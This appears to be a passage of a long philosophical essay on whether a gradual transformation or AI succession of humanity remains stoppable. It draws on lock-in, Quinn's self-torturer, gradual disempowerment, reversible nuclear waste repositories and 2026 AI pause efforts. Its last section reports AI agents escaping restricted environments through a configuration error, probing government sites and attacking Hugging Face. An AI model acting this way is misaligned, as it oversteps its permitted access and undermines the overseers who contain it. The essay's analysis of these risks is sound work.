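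The institution must then keep acting on those values. Its AI systems might drift from them as they learn new things, so the institution could compare the systems with fresh copies of the original or have many copies vote. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this step because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen set of goals. They also say they can't rule out every source of drift.

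Finally, a regime has to survive its enemies to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and if loyal machines did its policing, it wouldn't depend on soldiers who might join a revolt. Its rulers might not die of old age either, although that may matter less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

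Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible but say much less about how likely they are. MacAskill goes further and thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects on the very long-term future. In one of his central cases of lock-in, those in power could change their policies at any time but never want to. Premise (4) would then fail because they would not want to stop, even though they would still have every technical means of doing so.

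People might even edit their own minds in ways that would leave them unable to regret the transformation, however badly it went. MacAskill imagines a future in which a zealot uses this kind of editing to make a belief unshakeable. Someone might also choose to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire.

Lock-in also doesn't have to be complete from the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last real chance to stop might therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

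He also wonders whether moral progress depends on new generations growing up without their elders' convictions. If so, it would be particularly unwise to rely on people reconsidering universal uploading later, because the first uploads, who had chosen it, could remain in charge indefinitely.

### Who would have to keep a say

The option to stop keeps much more of its value if some people stay unaltered and have the power to halt the process. A right to be consulted wouldn't give them that power, and neither would an equal vote once they were in the minority. But the staged plan could be set to end unless separate majorities of uploads and of everyone else renewed it. If only 40 per cent of the unaltered were in favour, it would then halt, however many uploads there were. The same rule could protect the uploads by requiring their consent to any reversal.

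To be a useful check, unaltered people also need to be independent of the uploads. If their pensions came from taxes on the uploads' work, they might approve each new stage for the money. They would need their own scientists as well, or they would have to take the uploads' word for how the programme was going.

The altered people's votes would also be more informative if some of them had a practical way to reverse the change, and if the law forbade anyone to design their opinion of the programme.

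The technology that makes lock-in possible could help protect these arrangements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI system could, for instance, enforce the unaltered group's veto for a thousand years. But somebody would first have to define "unaltered", and the system would enforce any mistake in the definition. They would have to decide, for example, whether the term covered a woman with an implant for epilepsy or a man whose great-grandparents had edited a gene.

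## Whether gradual change keeps stopping possible

A transition that takes two hundred years gives people many chances to stop it, but this helps only if at some point they can see a reason to stop and still have the power to do so. Later decision-makers might learn that a change is bad and continue anyway. When change is gradual, even well-informed people who intend to stop in time may fail to, because they may never reach a step that looks worth refusing.

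### A dial with a thousand settings

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, though he can easily feel it between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 he would gladly return the whole $10 million to have the device switched off.

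Each week the man may try out different settings before the dial goes back to where it was, so he has the information he needs. His preferences also stay the same. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0 because it feels the same and pays $10,000, and for the same reason he prefers each later setting, up to 1,000, to the one before it. Yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes this as a preference loop. If he acts on his preference every week, after 19 years he will be in constant pain that he would never have accepted for the money.

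Slowing him down doesn't help. If he waited a year between steps, he would take a thousand years to reach the top, but each year he would have the same reason to go on. He would have refused a single jump from 0 to 1,000 for $10 million. So the gradual version is more dangerous for him than the sudden one, even though it gives him a thousand chances to stop.

Defenders of orthodox decision theory deny that Quinn's self-torturer can reasonably prefer the higher setting in every neighbouring pair. This may not matter much for a society, because if some steps cause harm that people can't detect, people will accept those steps anyway.

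### Radical enhancement in moderate steps

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Nicholas Agar, who also argued against uploading, approved of moderate enhancements, which keep people's abilities within or just beyond the present human range. He rejected radical ones, which go far beyond it. He thought that radically enhanced people might find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, and so lose touch with who they had been.

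"Weak transhumanism", proposed in 2023, tries to avoid this problem by repeating the moderate step in each generation. As with the small edits to memory that add up over ten generations, people would eventually have abilities we would call radical, although nobody would have gone through a radical change. Parents would give children many of the accumulated enhancements before birth or in infancy, before the children had formed an identity that the change could disrupt. Long gaps between stages would give scientists time to look for trouble, and each stage would need democratic approval. If the only available next step were radical, humanity should not take it.

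This is much more cautious than most transhumanist proposals, and a generation that saw something going wrong could decline to continue. But each generation might compare itself only with the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation's enhancements improve people's concentration by 10 per cent and weaken their attachment to their own children by 3 per cent. Every generation sees a clear gain and a loss too small to notice. After 25 generations, or roughly six centuries, concentration has increased more than tenfold, and attachment has fallen to 47 per cent of its original level. People at the start might have been horrified by that exchange, even though every generation could have voted for its own step.

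Weak transhumanism partly answers this, because it allows people to call off the project if evidence shows that the changes have left humanity worse off. In the example, though, a survey with a 5 per cent margin of error would not detect a single step. It would detect the decline if researchers compared people with their grandparents' generation, since two steps add up to almost 6 per cent.

Quinn's man differs from us in three ways. He can sample the highest setting in advance, but nobody can sample life after 25 enhancements, so we are worse placed than he is. He also continues to hate pain, while people whose attachments had weakened might not miss the stronger ones. Finally, he lives through the whole sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone too fragmented over time to have any lasting concerns may be unable to avoid choosing inconsistently, and humanity over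 six centuries may be more like that person than like Quinn's man.

Even if people had good reason to accept every step in Quinn's puzzle, they may not have had good reason to accept the whole series. The puzzle doesn't show that moderate steps usually lead to terrible outcomes. If the enhancements had no hidden downside, the 25th generation might simply be better off.

### Fixing the stopping point in advance

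The usual advice to the self-torturer is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) explains a method for choosing one, suggested by the philosopher Erik Carlson. Since neighbouring settings feel the same, the man should compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. For enhancement, this would mean asking people to judge the likely combined result of ten rounds before they vote on the first.

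When he reaches setting 300, however, moving to 301 will feel no worse and will earn him another $10,000. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that he should still keep to the plan, because the same reasoning will apply at 301 and at every later setting, and if he gives in to it he can expect to regret it in the end. This is a good reason for a man who will still be able to feel regret, but it would carry less weight with a generation whose enhancements had made them content with whatever happened.

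White has a different objection. Suppose the man makes no plan, vaguely expects to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has obviously gone wrong. White therefore proposes that before each step, the man should ask whether that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the beginning, even if he never adopted one. This makes him compare each new setting with all the earlier ones, including 0, instead of only with the one just before it.

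A parliament could use White's test at every vote by asking whether people at the start would have had good reason to accept every step up to and including the next one. But the test applies only to someone who could foresee their future choices well enough to plan for them, and only if nothing relevant has changed unforeseeably. A central reason to go slowly is that we expect to be surprised. People in 2030 might set a limit that their descendants in 2200 know to be far too strict or too lax.

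A permanent limit would stop people from using what they learn on the way, but a limit that anybody can change gives little protection against "just one more step". White reports that Quinn thought new information was the only good reason to abandon a sensible plan. A constitution could adopt this rule, allowing later generations to move the limit if they had new evidence, but not merely because the next step seemed harmless. Somebody would then have to judge what counted as new evidence, and people who wanted the next enhancement would probably find something to put forward.

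Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the man doesn't need a plan. He has a "vague project", which is to live without too much pain, and no single turn of the dial makes it fail. Writing a book is similar, because no particular hour of work is essential, but someone who skips all of them will have no book. The man is permitted to refuse the money at any sensible point, and he is irrational only if he never does. This may well be the right account of his mistake, but it is less useful as a guide for a society, because each generation can correctly say that it doesn't have to be the one that stops.

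### When institutions no longer need people

Quinn's man can always refuse to turn the dial. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how humanity could gradually lose the power to refuse further change. They call this process "gradual disempowerment", and it doesn't require AI systems to rebel. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to run them. That need weakens as AI replaces human labour and thought.

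In a hypothetical country, the government gets most of its money from taxes on wages. Ministers need citizens to be healthy, educated and fairly content, because revenue falls if they aren't, and a general strike would stop the trains. Firms then begin to replace workers with cheaper AI systems. Taxes on those firms replace taxes on wages, and a strike no longer stops anything. The police need fewer officers who might refuse an order. AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, which gives whoever directs them new ways to influence voters and makes it harder for voters to organise. Elections still take place, but politicians have less and less to lose by ignoring the public.

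Each of these changes makes the others easier. Firms that grow rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it, and people used to taking advice from machines may object less to letting machines govern.

Any single decision in this story could be reversed. An insurance company that gives its claims to an AI system could hire its clerks back the following year. But a company that did so alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and a country that turned back alone might fall behind its neighbours. Many companies and countries would have to act together, and by then ordinary people would have lost most of their means of making them do it, so the change as a whole may be irreversible. This is almost the opposite of Quinn's case, in which each step is permanent.

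Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be global and permanent, and might end in human extinction. They say it could happen even if each AI system did what its designers intended, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. If they are right, premise (4) could fail in a slow transition without anyone changing their values or wanting the result. People would still have the information and the wish to stop, but they couldn't do so because nobody would need to listen to them.

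### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in stories of this kind, feedback always makes matters worse and hardly anybody fights back. In reality, people who lose their jobs or their say tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

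Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. AI will therefore probably spread at different speeds and with different results. In some places, people whose livelihoods depend on AI could end up in open conflict with people it has excluded.

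These are good reasons not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but the historical examples are less encouraging than they look. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and they acted when employers still needed workers. People would also have to resist early, while strikes and votes still mattered, and the early steps seem the most harmless. As Jedlička notes, Kulveit and colleagues assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

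*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that the danger is perhaps ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. It also argues that human beings are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems that share our aims could be a great improvement, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

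The last objection concerns the uncertainty in premise (1) about whether the outcome would be good. The suggestion that we could respond to problems as they emerge is more important here, because it works only if they emerge while people still have influence.

Loyal AI advisers might help, because if everyone had one, citizens would be harder to fool and better able to organise. But loyal advisers on opposite sides can still leave everybody worse off. Two countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat, and both diplomats might recommend building more weapons because neither side can trust the other to stop. It is an open question whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everybody becomes cleverer together, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment depends on the answer.

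### Who is left to compare with

Slow change has advantages for people who want to stop in time. Some harms take years to appear, however fast the change happens. Courts, elections and scientific studies also take time, and they can't keep up with a transformation that is over in a month. If countries adopt a technology at different speeds, the slower ones can see how it affects the others.

The last advantage depends on whether the change spreads gradually from person to person or happens gradually to everyone together. Under the gradual plan for uploading, in which 1 per cent of people upload each year, researchers can compare those who have changed with those who haven't. If everybody instead merges with machines together, by 1 per cent a year, nobody is unaltered after ten years, and researchers can compare people only with old records and memories of how they used to be. Both transitions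 take a century, but people can see clearly what the change has done only in the first. Weak transhumanism resembles the second, since each generation would ideally move up together.

People notice sudden change much more easily than gradual change. If a fault destroyed a thousand uploaded minds in one afternoon, a government might ban uploading the next day, whereas the loss of two a week for ten years might lead only to a series of reports. A scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Jedlička also criticises, uses the image of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies, though real frogs generally jump out. But if all humanity were transformed suddenly, people might have no time to respond. Sudden change is therefore easier to stop only if it begins with part of humanity, or if people have to agree to it beforehand.

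### Popper and Collingridge on correctable change

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that how people carry out a reform matters more than its pace. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with utopian engineering. A utopian reformer starts from a plan for a whole ideal society, while a piecemeal reformer picks a particular evil, such as poverty in old age, and changes one institution to reduce it. The piecemeal reformer then compares the actual results with the expected ones, and avoids changing so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which effect.

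Popper thought a reform could be large and still be piecemeal, as long as people expected mistakes and could find and correct them. He also warned that an ideal society would take longer than a lifetime to build, and that the builders' successors might no longer share the ideal.

By this standard, small steps can still be utopian. A clinic that edits out a painful disease and checks on the children afterwards is doing piecemeal work. But a programme of small steps towards a posthuman species pursues a distant ideal, and its supporters may treat a disappointing result as a reason to take the next step rather than to stop. Weak transhumanism could be piecemeal or utopian, depending on whether each generation judged its step on its merits or as progress towards the goal.

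David Collingridge was less confident that people could correct their mistakes once they had found them. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) sets out what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much else has adapted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was leaded petrol. Manufacturers had designed engines to use it and oil companies had built refineries to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing the engines and refineries too.

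Slowness helps with only half of this dilemma, because it gives people more time to discover the harm but also gives the rest of society more time to adapt to the change. If a merger with machines took a century, schools could come to assume that every pupil had an implant, and employers could design all their jobs for people with one.

Since nobody can foresee every harm, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct. He gave four criteria: people should be able to discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply, the system should be easy to control, the decision should leave later options open, and little should be lost if the assumptions behind the decision turn out to be wrong.

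A removable implant that a few thousand people use meets these criteria fairly well if they can still work and look after themselves without it. Destructive uploading does badly on all of them except perhaps control, since an operator can pause software at any time. If two methods of uploading worked equally well and one left the brain alive, Collingridge's criteria would favour that one even if it cost much more. They don't favour a slower version of the destructive method unless the extra time is used to make it easier to correct.

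### A repository that has to stay open

Institutions that plan to bury radioactive waste have tried harder than most to keep their decisions correctable. A French law of 2006 requires any deep repository to be reversible for at least a hundred years. A second law, in 2016, defined reversibility as letting later generations either continue with the next phase or reconsider earlier choices and change the solution. The repository must start with a pilot phase and be reviewed regularly, and it can't close permanently unless parliament passes another law.

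The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has published a scale that shows how retrieval becomes harder as the work proceeds.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What it would take to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before burial | Ordinary lifting equipment |
| 2 | Underground, in an open disposal cell | Running the placement process backwards |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
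| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Digging out the filled tunnels and re-equipping them |
| 5 | In a closed repository | New shafts or tunnels from the surface |
| 6 | In the distant future, with decayed containers | Mining for the waste itself |

Operators take each step on the scale deliberately, knowing beforehand how much harder it will make retrieval, and no single step is the point of no return. Every stage is therefore a natural checkpoint. A programme of human transformation could publish a similar scale. For a merger with machines, the stages might run from an implant that a surgeon can remove without harm, through one that has taken over work the brain can no longer do, to one that no surgeon knows how to remove.

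The seals that make waste hard to retrieve also make it safer. An open repository needs pumps, guards and a government that pays for them, while a sealed one is supposed to protect people even if they forget it exists. Keeping retrieval easy for a thousand years would mean relying on a thousand years of competent government. A transformation might involve a similar trade-off. For instance, society could keep the uploads' original bodies alive in case they wanted to return, but this would be expensive and could go badly wrong.

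A hundred years is also short compared with the life of the waste. Environmental groups argued before France's Constitutional Council that the law would deprive later generations of the choice, because it doesn't guarantee reversibility after a century. In 2023 the Council accepted that parliament had to consider the ability of future generations to meet their own needs, but it found the safeguards sufficient and upheld the law.

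A legal promise of reversibility may also fail in practice. StocaMine, a store for toxic industrial waste in an old potash mine in Alsace, opened in 1999 with a commitment that its operators could remove the waste. A fire in 2002 ended deliveries. Experts and officials then argued for years about what to do, while the salt slowly closed in around the containers and made retrieval harder. Workers eventually removed a small part of the roughly 44,000 tonnes, and the government decided to seal in the rest.

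Human transformation would be much harder to manage than either waste site. Unlike waste, transformed people could multiply, vote and want to stay as they are, and there could be more money in speeding up their transformation than there is in burying waste faster. If it is hard to keep a decision correctable even for waste, a law that merely declares uploading reversible shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

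### Better checkpoints

Checkpoints can fail in the same way as the self-torturer's weekly choice. In the example of weakening attachment, people who vote after each generation and consider only the latest change will always see too little to worry about. If they voted after every third generation instead, using a survey that compared people with the original starting point, they would see a decline of almost 9 per cent at the first vote. Fewer checkpoints could therefore give better protection, if people used them to make wider comparisons.

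A review every twenty years might come just after people had lost the power to act on it. To guard against gradual disempowerment, a country could instead require a new decision at certain points, for example when wages fall below half of its tax base or before it closes its last school for human civil servants. Such a checkpoint would come at the right moment whether the change was fast or slow. Firms and ministries might rearrange their accounts to avoid triggering it, so somebody independent would have to check whether the conditions had been met.

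If some people stayed unaltered, these comparisons could use living people as the starting point instead of records. Those people could also preserve skills that everyone else had lost. But to stay independent, they would need to be numerous enough to run their own farms, hospitals and schools.

Weak transhumanism treats an unenhanced group mainly as a problem. Agar, like the supporters of a treaty against "species-altering" changes, feared that enhanced people would treat the rest as inferiors, so the gradual approach tries to avoid a mixed society. Enhancing everyone together reduces the risk of one group dominating another, but the option argument counts against it, because nobody would be left who could show what humanity has given up.

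It would be wrong to keep people unaltered for the benefit of everyone else. Their children would have to be free to leave, and many might. If a tenth of each generation left and the rest only replaced themselves, the group would shrink to about a third of its size in ten generations. The Amish in North America lose some of their young people, but their numbers grow because they have large families. They avoid much modern technology out of conviction, and a population that stayed unaltered out of conviction would probably last longer than one that a government paid to stay unaltered.

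### How slow is slow enough

How much slowness people need depends on when they notice a problem and when they lose the power to deal with it. Let *L* be the length of the transition in years. A serious fault becomes plain when a share *a* of the change is complete, people lose the ability to halt when a share *c* is complete, and they need *R* years to organise a response. They can stop in time only if

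*aL* + *R* < *cL*.

When *c* is larger than *a*, *L* must therefore be greater than *R*/(*c* − *a*). If the fault becomes plain at 30 per cent, control disappears at 50 per cent and a response takes ten years, the transition has to last more than 50 years. If the fault also takes 30 years to appear in the people affected, *R* rises to 40 years and the transition has to last more than 200.

| Length of transition | Fault becomes plain | Response is ready | Control is lost | Can people stop? |
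|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Year 6 (30%) | Year 16 | Year 10 (50%) | No |
| 100 years | Year 30 (30%) | Year 40 | Year 50 (50%) | Yes |
| 1,000 years | Year 300 (30%) | Year 310 | Year 250 (25%) | No |
| 200 years | Year 120 (60%) | Year 130 | Year 100 (50%) | No |

All the numbers are invented. The outcomes in the first and second rows differ only because one transition is slower, but better preparation could have the same effect. If an assembly with the authority to halt the transition already existed and could act within a year, even the 20-year transition could be stopped, because the minimum length of a stoppable transition would fall from 50 years to five.

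In the 1,000-year case, people lose control before the fault becomes clear, so no pace is slow enough. They would have to discover the fault sooner, perhaps through a trial in a small community, or retain the power to stop the change for longer. Gradual disempowerment would be like this if people began to object only after their objections could no longer have any effect.

The 200-year transition is twice as long as the one that people can stop, but it is so gradual that each generation compares itself only with its parents. Nobody recognises the fault until 60 per cent of the change is complete, in year 120, and the point of no return passes in year 100. If comparison with an unaltered population again revealed the fault at 30 per cent, in year 60, people could be ready to stop by year 70.

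## What follows if the transition cannot be stopped or undone

In the thousand-year transition, people lost control in year 250, fifty years before the fault became plain. They might have called the change irreversible both before and after that date, but before it they could still have refused to go on. People who discuss humanity's transformation often run together three claims:

1. The change would be permanent, but people can still decline to make it.
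2. The change will happen whatever anyone decides.
3. The change has already passed the point of no return.

Permanence means that a change could not be undone, inevitability means that it will happen, and lateness means that the chance to prevent it has already passed. Destructive uploading might well be permanent, but nobody has yet uploaded a person, and everyone could continue to refuse it. An inevitable change can be easy to reverse. For example, a government might be certain to introduce a new tax next year and able to abolish it the year after. Someone who makes the lateness claim might think that AI successors became unavoidable once enough companies knew how to train large models, even though no human being has lost any power yet.

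Only the claim that the change is permanent supports the option argument. People gain from what they learn by waiting only if they can still refuse the change after bad news, and they can't if it is inevitable or if it is already too late to stop it. A campaigner who argues that we must keep our options open because the change is inevitable and permanent has given us a reason for alarm, but has also denied that we can refuse it.

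### How sure of inevitability we would have to be

In the worked example, acting now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 60, because humanity refuses the transformation if it learns that the result would be bad. Let *s* now stand for the chance that the transition goes ahead whatever people learn. Waiting is then worth

60 − 40*s*,

since there is a 0.4 chance of bad news, and in that case humanity still suffers the loss of 100 with probability *s*. Waiting becomes worse than acting now once *s* exceeds 0.75. When *s* is 1, waiting is worth 20, which is 10 less than acting now. Humanity would know exactly what was coming, would be unable to prevent it, and would have missed the early benefit.

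The calculation is the same as for decision-makers who ignore a warning, but the remedy may be different. If an assembly fails to stop a bad programme because its members profit from it, replacing them might solve the problem, but it would make no difference if a rival country was going to transform everyone anyway.

People who say "it's coming anyway, so we may as well get on with it" therefore need to be very confident that nobody could stop a bad transition. If they think the chance of that is 60 per cent, waiting is still worth 36, and they should wait. The threshold depends on how likely the transformation is to turn out well. If the chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent, acting now is better only when *s* is above 0.8. If the chance is 80 per cent, *s* only has to be above 0.5.

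They also need to say who "anyone" is. A single company may be right that its refusal would change nothing, because five others would carry on. But all six companies and their governments might be able to change the outcome together. The company might put *s* at 0.95 when it considers its own decision and at 0.3 when it considers a joint one (both figures are invented). Many claims that a technology is inevitable seem to be true only for a decision-maker acting alone.

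*s* can also change. If new treaties and inspections reduced it from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of waiting would rise from 24 to 40. Humanity would otherwise act at once and get 30, so it could give up as much as 10 to gain the means to stop without ending up worse off. But people who are convinced that stopping is impossible won't try to gain those means, so their belief will help keep *s* high.

Lateness can also be a matter of degree. Once all of humanity has made an irreversible change, nobody can gain by waiting. But if only a fifth of humanity has uploaded, the other four-fifths can still refuse. If the gains and losses are proportional to the number of people, the value of learning falls from 40 when nobody has committed to 32 when a fifth of humanity has, and to 20 when half has. So the option argument is strongest before anybody commits, and someone who says it is too late may have shown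 only that part of the change can no longer be prevented. But if the people who have already changed can force everyone else to follow, the option disappears well before the last person uploads.

### Two pairs of transitions

In the test proposed at the start, nobody can stop either the ten-year transition or the two-hundred-year one, and both have the same outcome. Someone could still have several reasons to prefer the slower one.

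One reason to go slowly is that the result arrives later. In the worked example, the later state is worth 20 on average, so postponing it is a loss. If the chance of a good outcome were 40 per cent instead of 60, the later state would be worth −20 on average, and each year of delay would be a gain. This reason depends on expecting the change to be bad, and it doesn't require anyone to learn anything.

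A slow transition can also spare the people who are already alive. A society that took two hundred years could leave every existing person as they are and alter only those not yet born, whereas one that took ten would have to alter or displace billions of people who had planned their lives around being human. I suspect most people care more about sparing existing people than about the number of years. One could check this by imagining a ten-year transition that also left existing people alone.

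People may also want time to prepare. Villagers who can't stop the government from building a dam would still rather have ten years' notice than ten days', because they need to find new homes and move their dead. This preparation has value even if the villagers already know everything about the dam and have no say in where it goes. Unlike an option, which lets people choose between outcomes, preparation makes a fixed outcome less painful.

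Consent is more difficult, because time makes it possible only if people can say no and have that answer respected. If the villagers can't refuse, ten years of meetings will not produce consent, although they may help people understand the project and come to terms with it. A society that couldn't prevent uploading in general might, for instance, still let anyone who wished stay biological, so each individual would have an option that humanity as a whole had lost.

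The test excludes one further reason by assuming that both transitions end in the same place. In practice people may be unable to prevent a transition but able to influence what it leads to. Suppose that *s* is 1, but that bad news enables people to reduce the later loss from 100 to *D*, which they couldn't do if they had acted at once. Waiting is now worth

60 − 0.4*D*,

and this is more than 30 whenever *D* is below 75. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when the transition is certain, provided that a warning lets people avoid more than a quarter of the damage. Someone who wants a slow transition in order to steer it is still relying on the option argument, and needs all the same premises.

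Suppose two transitions both last two hundred years, but an assembly has the power to end only one of them. Their pace is the same, so slowness can't explain a preference for the one with the assembly. In the worked example, with full learning and an assembly that uses its power well, the difference is 40. Someone who cares only that each generation resembles the last would have no reason to prefer either. Someone nearly certain that the result would be good might prefer the transition without the assembly, for fear that a foolish majority would end the other.

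Most people would probably choose the stoppable version in this second pair, and many would also choose the slow version in the first. To find out whether slowness or the ability to stop matters more to them, we could ask them to choose between a ten-year transition that people can stop and a two-hundred-year transition that they can't. A strict defender of the option argument should choose the ten-year transition if its faults would appear within a few years. If the faults would take thirty years to appear, the transition would be over before anyone saw them, so the power to stop it would be worth very little and the defender would have no strong reason to choose it.

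### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Nobody has tried to stop a transformation or succession of humanity, so there is no direct evidence of whether people could. The closest precedent is the attempt during 2026 to slow AI development. The people involved mostly wanted to make AI safe, and few were asking whether AI systems should ever replace humanity.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second halt in three months. The earlier one followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams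 of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and then resumed training on 1 October. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They said they hadn't verified the repairs, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to Condon.

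Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

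Sources disagree about how much this delay slowed anything. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. They could both be right, because a company that pauses pretraining for six weeks may lose much of its lead but barely delay dangerous AI if its other research continues.

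Governments have also temporarily halted some AI deployments. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. These measures restricted the use of finished models but left both companies free to train new ones.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a collective slowdown don't yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were in effect asking for a lower *s*. They didn't say that anyone should use the option, so someone who expects AI to go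 well could still sign as a precaution.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has a much more detailed plan. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group believes that people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare for it and solve the problems it brings. In the terms used above, he is asking for time to prepare and to steer.

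Lifland, who works for the same group, recommends a policy that would also reveal how stoppable AI is. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to go ahead, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Nobody would have to guess *s* beforehand, but a rival might gain ground during the talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty and acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

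President Trump refused to slow down, telling reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. His position had softened a little by November, when he said that he and President Xi of China both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. He ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

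On 30 November several leading AI companies asked for limits again. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed capping how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as companies proved their safeguards. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, but didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei asked Congress for several measures, including a power to block the training of dangerous models. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

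### What the pauses say about stopping a succession

These events are good evidence against the most extreme version of the claim that it is too late. People at OpenAI could stop training its most capable models when they decided to, and people in government could keep finished models off the market. AI development still depends on staff, money and buildings that people control.

They provide much less evidence about a collective halt. In each case one company stopped for days or weeks while its competitors carried on, and the company or government that imposed the halt intended to end it. A halt to succession might have to cover every capable country and last for decades, and people would have to maintain it while the technology became cheaper and more tempting. The fact that nobody has tried anything like that with AI doesn't show that it would fail.

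A pause for safety also addresses a narrower question than a pause before succession would. OpenAI restarted once it believed that its agents could no longer easily escape. AI systems could be completely obedient and pass every such test, and people could still hand over more and more decisions until humanity had no power left, as accounts of gradual disempowerment describe. Altman and Brockman come close to this worry when they write that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". But their ceiling depends on evidence of safe control, and a society could meet that condition without deciding whether it wants successors.

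Trump's refusal is also weaker evidence for inevitability than it seems. The formula depends on what people would do after learning that the transition would be bad, and Condon reports that Trump thinks the fears are overblown. He might agree to slow the transition if he saw proof. OpenAI's own pauses followed alarming incidents, not general arguments. But proof might come too late, or in a form that each side could dispute. A high *s* is therefore a reasonable guess about AI at present, but nobody has evidence that reliably places it above or below 0.75.

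Amodei's two essays combine these claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" and wanted a year or two more for alignment research and public deliberation. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the simple models of that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility is a claim about *s*, while undesirability is a judgement about benefits and rivals that would hold even if everyone could stop. He added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. His case for slowness mostly concerns steering, so it could still hold if a collective halt proved impossible.

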